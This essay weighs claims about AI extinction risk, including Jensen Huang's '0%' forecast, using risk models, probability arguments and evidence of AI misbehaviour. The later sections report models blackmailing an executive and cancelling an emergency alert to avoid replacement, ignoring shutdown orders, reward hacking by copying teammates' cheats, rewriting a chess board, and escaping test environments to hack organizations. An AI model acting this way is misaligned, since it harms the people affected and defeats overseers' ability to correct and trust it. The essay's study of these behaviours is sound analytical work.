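Engineers in older industries often have such evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces their methods to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its engineers worked backwards from a disaster, such as damage to a reactor's core, to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They also worked forwards from an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, to what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. Core damage is too rare to count, but engineers can observe many of the smaller failures.

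SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, has adapted this approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events by the chance that the whole sequence succeeds and by the harm it does. Suppose 100 criminals each attempt ten attacks a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI lets the criminals attempt twice as many attacks and raises their success rate to 8%, the expected loss rises to $32 million a year.

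In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models, for crimes ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a state. They first used past cases and industry data to estimate the losses without useful AI. Then they linked the models to two tests of AI hacking ability: Cybench, with 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. For instance, experts estimated how likely attackers were to complete a given stage of a ransomware attack using AI that could solve a particular test problem.

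For each input, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The researchers turned each answer into a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely different values are. A computer then picked a random value from each distribution, combined the values into an annual loss in dollars, and repeated this many times. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible losses that reflects the experts' uncertainty.

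In seven of the nine models, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected losses. The researchers rightly advised against using the exact figures for decisions. The ransomware model for small businesses alone required about 50 estimates from each expert. Only nine of the 43 specialists they approached took part, and they covered only that scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. Where they could compare the two groups, the human experts expected a much larger rise in losses than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. One human expert gave a figure for AI-assisted crime that was a third of the figure for crime without AI, apparently having overlooked the latter.

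Even so, these models have an advantage over Carlsmith's calculation. They start from recorded crimes and measured AI abilities, and their predictions can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real losses stay the same, the researchers know that some of their inputs were wrong.

The method can't yet give a probability of extinction, mainly because it estimates how much AI adds to an existing danger. For a kind of attack that has never happened, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying that by any amount of AI assistance still gives zero. Murray and colleagues wrote that wholly new threats would need a different approach. They also thought their method probably underestimates the total harm when much of it comes from rare, enormous disasters, of which extinction is the most extreme.

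Loss of control is harder still to assess. Jackson and colleagues explain that conventional risk assessment works when engineers can identify in advance the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended environment. Work on the problem is at an early stage. Barrett, Bruvere and Vergani (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, were still trying to help people identify its possible causes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and proposes estimating how likely each of the most promising methods of control is to succeed. With those estimates, some of the inputs to a calculation like Carlsmith's would be measured.

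### What an exact zero commits a forecaster to

Huang has not published a calculation for his "0% chance" that AI will end the world by 2030. According to TechSpot, he had earlier declined to answer directly when an interviewer asked about Elon Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI could destroy humanity. Taken literally, zero is the most confident answer possible, though it may sound like a cautious refusal to speculate.

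Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, shows why. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that AI will end the world by 2030, then learns of an event that would be 1,000 times more likely if the world were heading for that outcome than if it weren't. This should multiply their odds by 1,000, raising their estimate to about one in 1,000. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength should raise it to about 50%. But someone who starts at exactly zero has odds of zero, which stay at zero when multiplied by 1,000, so no evidence could change their mind.

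Cromwell's rule is the advice never to assign a probability of zero to anything that is logically possible. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who once begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken.

Forecasters can also measure how bad a mistaken zero is with the logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −log₂(p), where p is the probability the forecaster assigned to what actually happened. A forecast of 0.1% gets a penalty of 0.0014 points if the event doesn't happen and about 10 points if it does. A forecast of 0% avoids the 0.0014-point penalty if the event doesn't happen, but gets an infinite penalty if it does.

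Other scoring rules are less severe. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the result, so a mistaken 0% gets a penalty of 1 and a mistaken 1% gets 0.98, which is almost as bad. After an extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. We can make the same point with a bet instead of a scoring rule, since a person who really believed the chance was zero should be willing to stake everything they own against a penny. Few people who say "zero" in an interview would accept that bet on a question this complicated.

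Huang was speaking to a television reporter and probably meant that the danger was too small to matter, which is a more reasonable claim. Any probability below 0.5% rounds to 0%, including the superforecasters' estimate of 0.0001% for extinction by 2030. Dina objected that the AI laboratories themselves don't use zero, but publish risk estimates and capability thresholds meant for operating under uncertainty. However, companies need such thresholds even for very unlikely events, so their existence is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

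Calling a risk "too small to matter" still requires a standard, and aviation, one of Huang's favourite comparisons, has one. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Over four years of continuous flight, that would allow each such kind of failure a chance of about 0.0035%, or one in 28,500. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 would meet that standard, but an estimate of 0.4% would miss it by a factor of more than 100, although both round to zero. The aviation rule covers accidents that kill at most a few hundred people on board.

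### Comparing forecasts with different deadlines

Huang's forecast covers about four years and Evan Hubinger's covers ten, so comparing them requires a conversion. If the chance of catastrophe each year is h, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself n times. A 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years means a 90% chance of getting through all ten:

(1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.9, so h = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year

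Over four years, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^(4/10), or about 4.1%.

This assumes the danger is the same every year, which is unlikely if AI keeps becoming more capable. If the danger roughly doubles each year and still adds up to 10% over the decade, the figure for the first four years is about 0.15%. If there is no danger until the sixth year, the four-year figure is zero. Hubinger said "more than 10%", so these are minimum figures for each pattern, and he did not say which pattern he expected.

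Carlsmith's revised estimate comes to about 0.2% a year, or 0.9% over four years, if the risk is spread evenly from May 2022 to 2070. That is above zero but less than a quarter of the figure for Hubinger's 10% on the same assumption.

Some estimates depend on an event instead of a date. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, in which AI passes through an 18-month period of very rapid improvement. The example gives a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies go at full speed and about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. Comparing this with Huang's forecast would also require the chance that such a period would finish before 2030. If that chance were 20% and companies went at full speed, the combined probability would be 15%.

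Other figures can't be converted. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to a question from the survey of AI researchers. The question sets no deadline, so we can't tell from the models' answers or the researchers' how much of the danger comes before 2030.

### Which statements conflict

Huang's "complete nonsense" remark to Axios (2026) had no time limit, so it conflicts with more of his opponents' claims than his "0%" for 2030 does.

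| Statement by others | Conflicts with "0%" by 2030? | Conflicts with "complete nonsense"? |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon: AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Yes | Yes |
| Hubinger: more than a 10% chance within ten years that AI kills everyone | Only if some of the danger comes before 2030 | Yes |
| Carlsmith: more than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 | Only if some of the danger comes before 2030 | Yes, if permanently losing power counts as the end of humanity |
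| Christiano: a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control very soon | Only if loss of control counts as the end of the world | Only if loss of control counts as the end of humanity |
| Amodei: rogue agents could soon do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | No | No |

Coxon's warning conflicts most clearly with Huang's estimate of zero. Hubinger's position also conflicts with it on most plausible assumptions, since someone who sees a 10% chance over ten years would rarely be certain that the first four years were safe. But Huang could accept all of Amodei's forecast without changing his number. An attack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would be a disaster and a good reason for stricter controls, but it would not end the world.

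### Expected loss, and where it breaks down

Whether a small probability matters depends on how much would be lost. Risk analysts multiply the probability of an event by the average loss if it happens, and call the result the expected loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an analyst must include losses from other outcomes separately. An estimate of the expected loss from extinction would therefore leave out the losses from an attack like the one Amodei described.

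With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.4% chance of extinction means 32 million expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance means 8,000, or about 2,000 a year over four years, which is more than airline crashes usually kill in a year. These are averages over many possible futures, and in nearly all of them nobody dies from this cause. Even so, two forecasts that both round to 0% can justify very different amounts of effort.

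The numbers become much larger if the calculation includes people who have not been born. In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom considered a future in which at least 10¹⁶ people, or ten million billion, live on Earth. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save, on average, 100 million lives. On that reasoning, almost any sacrifice today would be worthwhile if it had even a tiny chance of preventing extinction.

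Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But the stranger can keep naming larger numbers, and if they grow faster than the victim's belief in the threat shrinks, the expected loss from refusing will eventually exceed five dollars. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation and keep their money, though philosophers disagree about what the mistake is.

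It is also hard to know which action is safer when the probabilities are very small. A law that slowed AI down might have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction and the same chance of causing it, by delaying a medicine that would have stopped a terrible pandemic. Huang makes a similar argument when he says that warnings scare away the investment that makes AI safer. Nobody can estimate the law's two chances well enough to say which is larger, so multiplying them by vast numbers of lives doesn't show whether passing it would be safer.

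This objection is strong against anyone who relies on a tiny probability and an enormous future population, but much weaker against Hubinger or Carlsmith, whose estimates are above 10%. Counting only people now alive also limits what the argument can justify, because a one-in-a-trillion chance then gives an expected loss of less than a hundredth of one life. A small probability isn't always a reason for inaction, though. Aviation regulators act on chances of one in a billion per flight hour, and people don't consider this Pascal's mugging because engineers can count the smaller failures and test whether a remedy works.

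Huang could use the objection if he said that the danger was extremely small and gave reasons. If the probability of extinction were exactly zero, the expected loss from it would be zero too, and no precaution against it would be worth a dollar. But Huang advises shutting down laboratories that can't contain their experiments, which makes sense only if he thinks the chance of some very serious harm from AI is above zero.

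## What AI systems have done, and whether stories taught them to do it

When Carlsmith estimated in 2021 how likely AI systems were to seek power in ways nobody intended, he had very little observed behaviour to go on. Researchers have since recorded much more. Huang still treats the danger as hypothetical. In July 2026, according to Axios, he urged policymakers not to restrict AI on the basis of scenarios that had not materialised. In September he called them a "distraction", as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*.

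People who warn that AI could end the world also predict smaller events that should happen first and that we can already check for, such as AI systems resisting replacement or escaping the limits people set for them.

The evidence comes from staged tests, unplanned incidents and ordinary use. A staged test can show what a model will do, but only under conditions the tester chose. Unplanned incidents don't have that limit, but companies often decide which ones the public hears about. Ordinary use is the best guide to how often a behavior occurs, as long as somebody notices it.

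### The blackmail experiments

The best-known staged test is Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment", meaning misaligned behaviour by models that act as agents, published in June 2025. Anthropic and outside researchers tested 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary of the study, describes the method.

The researchers placed each model in an invented company, gave it the mission of promoting American industrial competitiveness, and let it read and send email. The messages showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that it was about to replace the model with a newer version, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. The researchers also ruled out harmless alternatives by having the model learn that the company's decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them would not change their minds.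 The model could then either accept failure or recognize that it could use the affair to threaten the executive.

A response counted as blackmail only if another AI model classified it as attempted blackmail and a simple program found threatening words in an email to the right address.

All 16 models blackmailed the executive at least some of the time. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports rates of 96% for Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In its written reasoning, Grok 3 Beta called the plan "risky and unethical" and then recommended it. In a more extreme version of the test, most of the models let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert when they faced both replacement and a conflict with his plans.

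When the researchers removed the threats to the model and its mission, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. So the blackmail was a response to those threats rather than random, as the theoretical argument about continued operation would lead us to expect.

The 96% is the share of runs in which a model resorted to blackmail in one scenario designed to tempt it. It doesn't measure how often models blackmail people in actual work. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real jobs usually offer other options. They called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived", and they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in the real world.

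Later Claude models do much better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how it responded, reports a rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5. A low rate on the test does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came close to zero, after Anthropic had trained it on made-up dilemmas closely resembling the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the test. The technology site Silicon Canals notes that later models may also have read descriptions of the test in their training data. If so, they may do well on it without having learned to behave better in general.

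### Whether the models were playing a part

The strongest scientific version of Huang's complaint comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

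Those attempts looked like a great success at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Earlier researchers had lived with their animals, badly wanted them to talk, and remembered the best moments without counting the rest.

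Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in the research on scheming. In one popular story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hires a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretends to be blind so that the worker will solve a CAPTCHA. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

They also argued that a sinister cover story can make an ordinary result sound alarming. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs but also to shut down, and it sometimes ignores the shutdown order. A model told to recommend one dessert might similarly waver after learning that another is better. Nobody would call that a threat to humanity, although the conflict is much the same. Few of the studies included a harmless version for comparison.

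The criticism applies directly to the blackmail test. Researchers wrote a story about a cornered AI, with a crime as the obvious next step, and a model continued the plot. Summerfield and colleagues compared such a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being willing to hurt anyone in real life. On this view, the test shows that models can write a blackmailer's part, but not that they tend to blackmail people.

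Summerfield and colleagues wrote that they wanted better methods because they took existential risk seriously, and they accepted some of the findings they examined. For example, they thought researchers had good evidence that OpenAI's o3 model often cheated at chess against a strong program, because it tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. They also accepted that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because chimpanzees were not getting rapidly cleverer.

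Researchers who run such tests have largely agreed that a claim about how often models misbehave needs proper comparisons, but they reply that the blackmail test was meant to find gaps in safety training. One clear case is enough to show that a developer's training doesn't always prevent blackmail. Car makers crash cars into concrete walls for a similar reason. Those tests show what happens in a crash, though they don't measure how common crashes are.

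The comparison with an actor also has a weakness, because a model with access to a real email account can send the threatening letter that an actor would only pretend to send. And if a model has no settled character apart from the parts it plays, its users will be dealing with the AI assistant character, so how that character behaves under pressure matters a great deal.

If a model blackmails people only because it thinks the situation is a game, convincing it that the situation is real should make it stop. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with a specially trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open model. The model blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs with no added information, and in the same number when its basic instructions included a statement that the scenario was real. The count was 20 when the statement was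 in the user's message and 8 when it was in a part of the prompt reserved for facts.

The researchers concluded that the statement made no clear difference. This is weak evidence that the model was not only playing, because its output had rarely described the scenario as a test before, so there may have been little suspicion to remove.

### Cheating among teams of agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) avoids several of these problems. It reports 17 experiments at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents. Vaid registered the experiments in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards, and in many of them he changed only one detail at a time. The experiments also contain no villain, affair or threat of shutdown for a model to recognise from a film.

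Each agent received a programming problem with several tests for checking the answer. One test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade the dishonest option of writing code designed to get past the faulty test. This would be reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the marking to earn a passing score.

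When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of one another's submissions. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some of the cheating came from one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence. When Vaid removed it from the instructions for teams, agents who had not yet seen anyone else's work cheated in 4 of 68.

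In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. He planted one persistent cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results are relevant to the hope Huang described on No Priors, that cheap AI would let millions of systems monitor any one of them. Vaid tried a version of this by adding an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer wrongly approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it there cheated anyway. Catching the cheats did not stop other agents from learning them, although a company could presumably reduce the problem by hiding rejected work.

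Other results are more encouraging for Huang. Warnings from honest agents worked well before a cheat was accepted. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents followed a single cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Models also differed greatly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid noted that an earlier Claude model had copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model in another team's study, so the ranking may depend on the task.

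The study is good evidence that agents can behave much worse in a group than they do alone, which matters because developers mostly test models alone. It covers only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating also did not always last, since all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rules when they moved on to a second problem.

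### Unplanned incidents and ordinary use

In summer 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had left test environments and reached real systems, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July. Two days later, Axios published Huang's remark about scenarios that had not materialised, although one of the smaller ones already had.

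The damage seems to have been limited. *News Analysis* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, found nothing in the companies' disclosures by early August to suggest huge thefts of data or lasting harm. It also quotes two British academics who thought people were drawing the wrong lesson. Andrew Soltan of Oxford pointed out that the testers had deliberately turned off the models' safeguards, and did not think this was a case of AI "going rogue on its own". Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London thought the main problem was a company's failure to contain its own test, and added that a warning about a model's remarkable hacking ability also advertises the model.

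Soltan's point makes the incidents less worrying as evidence about everyday products. It is less reassuring about testing, because developers have to turn off some safeguards to find out what a model can do, and containment matters most when those safeguards are off. Gkoutzis may be right about the publicity, but a company could boast about a model's abilities without admitting that it had lost track of what the model was doing.

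The UK AI Security Institute looked for similar behaviour in seven models, also under deliberately permissive conditions. Xinhua reports that the institute recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond the limits of the tests, but found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The behaviour varied a good deal between models, as it did in Vaid's experiments.

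There may be many more cases. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were or how many billions of tasks the models completed in the same period. Some of the incidents may also turn out to be trivial once investigated.

The evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring. Some of it comes from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These models can draw on a lot of information about how developers train AI, and their working gives them plenty of room to plan against people. Yet *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that their working shows no trace of such plans in regular training, even in the case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers put no pressure on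 it to make its working look harmless. The essay also acknowledges that reasoning models sometimes cheat.

The essay makes a fair point that if scheming were common, someone should have seen signs of it in the models' written reasoning. But that reasoning is an incomplete record. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but mentioned the hint in their reasoning only 20 to 30% of the time.

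### How far this is from extinction

None of the tests or disclosures involved an AI system that people proved unable to stop. The blackmailed executive was fictional, the cheating agents wrote bad code for a researcher, and the incidents of summer 2026 caused no reported lasting harm. To cause human extinction, a system would have to defeat a determined worldwide effort to stop it, and its goals would have to either include killing people or give no weight to their survival. It would also need to keep its hardware running after people were gone, unless its own survival did not matter to its goals. No experiment has come close to showing a system that meets all these conditions.

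The staged tests bear mainly on Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power. The blackmail results made that look harder, but Claude's blackmail rate then fell from 96% to zero within a year, which made it look easier. His fourth premise involves a trillion dollars of damage, far more than anyone has attributed to a misaligned system. The tests provide almost no evidence for or against his fifth, about the permanent loss of human power.

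Anthropic's own researchers make a similar distinction. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for a failure such as a tendency to blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. They added that aligning superintelligent AI was still an unsolved problem and that their methods could not rule out catastrophic behaviour in untested situations. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both worked on that study, publicly warned about human extinction four months later. Fixing the blackmail had evidently not removed their main worry, which concerned much more capable systems.

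Huang is right that the catastrophe itself has not happened, but he goes too far if he means that nothing the warnings predict has happened. His phrase "not grounded in science" is a fair criticism of an exact percentage for the risk of extinction, but not of the claim that models sometimes act against their instructions, which researchers have measured repeatedly.

### How a story could become behaviour

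The blackmail test raises a stranger possibility. Perhaps the models behaved like machines in science fiction because they had read so much of it.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed a language model an enormous amount of writing and adjust it to get better at predicting what comes next. To predict well, the model has to learn how different kinds of character behave. Given enough stories, it will predict that a detective notices mud on a visitor's boots, and that a ship's computer fights back when it discovers that the crew plan to switch it off.

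Developers then train the model to respond as a helpful AI assistant. The assistant is in effect another character, and the model already predicts how it will behave based on all the training text about AI. Safety training changes those predictions in the kinds of situation it covers, but in an unfamiliar situation the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. An inbox that reveals a secret affair and a plan to shut down the AI resembles the opening of a thriller, and the natural continuation is the threatening email. If the model controls a real email account, continuing the story this way sends a real threat.

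When AI models learn from text predicting that AI will turn on people, they become more likely to do so. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Other experiments suggest that models pick up whole characters in this way, as well as separate habits. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more widely when they acted as agents. The researchers then used further documents to break the association between such cheating and bad behaviour in general, and the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The models seem to have drawn a conclusion about what kind of character cheats.

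### Feeding models good and bad machines

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea directly in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by varying the text used to train models. They compared four models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, making it far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

One model was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, the researchers removed most of the text about AI, including passages about fictional machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

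The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one. In one scenario, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Some scenarios covered situations that also appeared in the artificial documents. The researchers wrote no matching documents for the others, to see whether any effect would spread.

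| What the model read | Misaligned answers, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned answers, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad machines had a small effect, raising misaligned answers by six percentage points, to 51%, in the situations they described and not at all elsewhere. A model choosing at random would give the misaligned answer half the time, so 51% doesn't show a consistent preference for misaligned answers. The documents about good machines had a much larger effect, which extended to situations they didn't describe. Removing most mentions of AI also reduced misaligned answers, which is the study's best evidence that existing writing about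 AI makes models worse.

Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to be assistants. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained only on ordinary text gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, and the one also pretrained on documents about good machines did so 9% of the time. Oddly, the model with the extra documents about bad machines now did better than the one without them. The researchers suggested that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned a lot about it. But when they added the documents about bad machines only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted.

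The study tested small models by having them choose between two written answers. This is much easier than completing a long task with real tools, which such small models can't do. Training was too expensive to repeat, so the researchers couldn't check how much the results varied by chance. The most important limit for Huang's claim is that they didn't isolate the effect of fiction. Their artificial documents included science-fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters. If such text teaches models to misbehave, safety researchers' warnings about misbehaviour may be partly responsible, along with fiction.

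### Where the blackmail came from

Anthropic considered three explanations for Claude's blackmail. Its safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training in other skills might have encouraged it as a side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap, so that Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the relevant training for Claude 4 had consisted of chats with a user, and it hardly covered a model working through an inbox by itself. Claude's behaviour also kept improving during later rounds of training, which should not have happened if that training was causing the problem.

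They thought Claude had "most likely" learned what to expect of AI systems from science fiction. One test gives this some support. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved noticeably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, but had apparently done less to change its expectations of AI systems in general.

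The researchers then tried to change those ideas with more stories. They had a model write fiction about AI characters that acted according to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on them reduced misbehaviour, and training an experimental model on a large collection of such stories and other documents about the constitution cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

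That is strong evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that stories caused the original problem. A remedy can work without reversing the cause, as aspirin does for a headache. To show that science fiction was the cause, Anthropic would have to train a version of Claude without it and check whether that version still blackmailed people. The study does not report such an experiment.

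Training without fiction also reduced misbehaviour. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to misbehave in situations very like the test. Its rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the assistant advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. The training seems to have worked when it gave Claude good reasons for behaving well, whether through stories or other material.

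Anthropic stated its conclusion more firmly in public. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as believing that the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Some reporters treated the explanation as settled. On 3 October Silicon Canals corrected an earlier article that had presented science fiction as the proven cause.

### What follows if the stories are to blame

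The Next Web explained the blackmail as pattern completion. The model had learned a pattern, the test matched it, and the model completed it. This explanation may be comforting because, on that reading, the model has no secret desire to survive and the blackmail is just a predictable ending.

But the executive would be no better off, because an agent that copies a hostile computer from a novel can still do whatever its access allows. Huang uses "science fiction" to mean that something won't happen. If the proposed mechanism is right, the popularity of a story about AI makes a model slightly more likely to act it out. Fiction would then be one cause of the risk, and calling a scenario fictional would be no reason to dismiss it.

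The explanation matters more for what developers should do. If models misbehave mainly by imitation, better training text should prevent much of the misbehavior, and Anthropic's results are encouraging. The theoretical argument suggests that the problem is harder to fix, since resisting shutdown is useful for many goals whether or not stories depict it. The blackmail test can't separate the two explanations. One model justified its threat by writing that being decommissioned would end its ability to pursue its mission, which fits the theoretical argument but is also what a computer in a story would think. Vaid's cheating agents fit neither explanation very well. They seem to have copied their teammates because they saw in the record a method that worked and signs that it was allowed.

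Imitation could also become more dangerous as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes Hubinger's worry that models may come to see themselves as superhuman AIs. Writing about superhuman AIs is much grimmer than writing about chatbots, so a model that saw itself as one would have worse examples to imitate, and by then it might be capable enough to follow them.

Huang could use this research to argue that people who publish frightening scenarios about AI may be helping to bring them about, because models are trained on those warnings. Tice and colleagues' results partly support this, since the model trained on very little text about AI behaved better than the one trained on the usual amount. But they also found that adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. A developer worried about what its models learn from the warnings can therefore add good examples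 to the training data, without needing anyone to stop publishing warnings.

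## Whether warnings do the damage he describes

Huang argues that warnings do damage. He claims that nearly all the talk about AI is about doom, and that fear keeps away investment that would make AI safer, stops workers and companies from using AI, and drives young people out of professions the country needs.

Huang often treats warnings of extinction and warnings of unemployment as one thing, and journalists have followed him. Tom's Guide's *People have painted a doomer narrative*, for instance, treated his remarks on No Priors as mainly about predictions of mass unemployment. But the two warnings give people different reasons to act. A student who expects AI to take over a profession has a reason to avoid it, whereas expecting AI to kill everyone gives a student no reason to choose one profession over another.

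### How much of the coverage is about doom

When Huang said that 90% of the messaging was about doom, he may have been thinking of what officials hear in private, which nobody has counted. For news coverage, there is data. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries. They date from January 2022 to October 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT and both open letters of 2023.

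An AI model picked out the 16,312 articles that reported harm and sorted the harms into categories. Only 7.24% of those articles mentioned existential risk, or less than 3% of all the articles about AI. About half of the articles on harm covered social problems such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal ones such as privacy and discrimination. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%.

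These figures are approximate. In a sample the researchers checked, the model had put about 15% of the harms in a plainly wrong category. They also couldn't collect most articles behind paywalls, and they counted a passing mention the same as a front-page story. But even if the true share were three times as high, existential risk would appear in only about 8% of articles about AI.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team's study of six countries, did not count existential risk separately. About 20% of the American articles on harm fell into the closest category, but that category combines AI escaping human control with ordinary faults and limitations, so stories about AI escaping control must have made up only part of it.

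Huang has more support for the idea that coverage became more alarmed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) measures how often articles used words associated with danger, such as "risk", "harm" and even "safe". The share of AI articles with any such words rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT to 44.8% afterwards, which is still less than half. Language of warning became three times as common.

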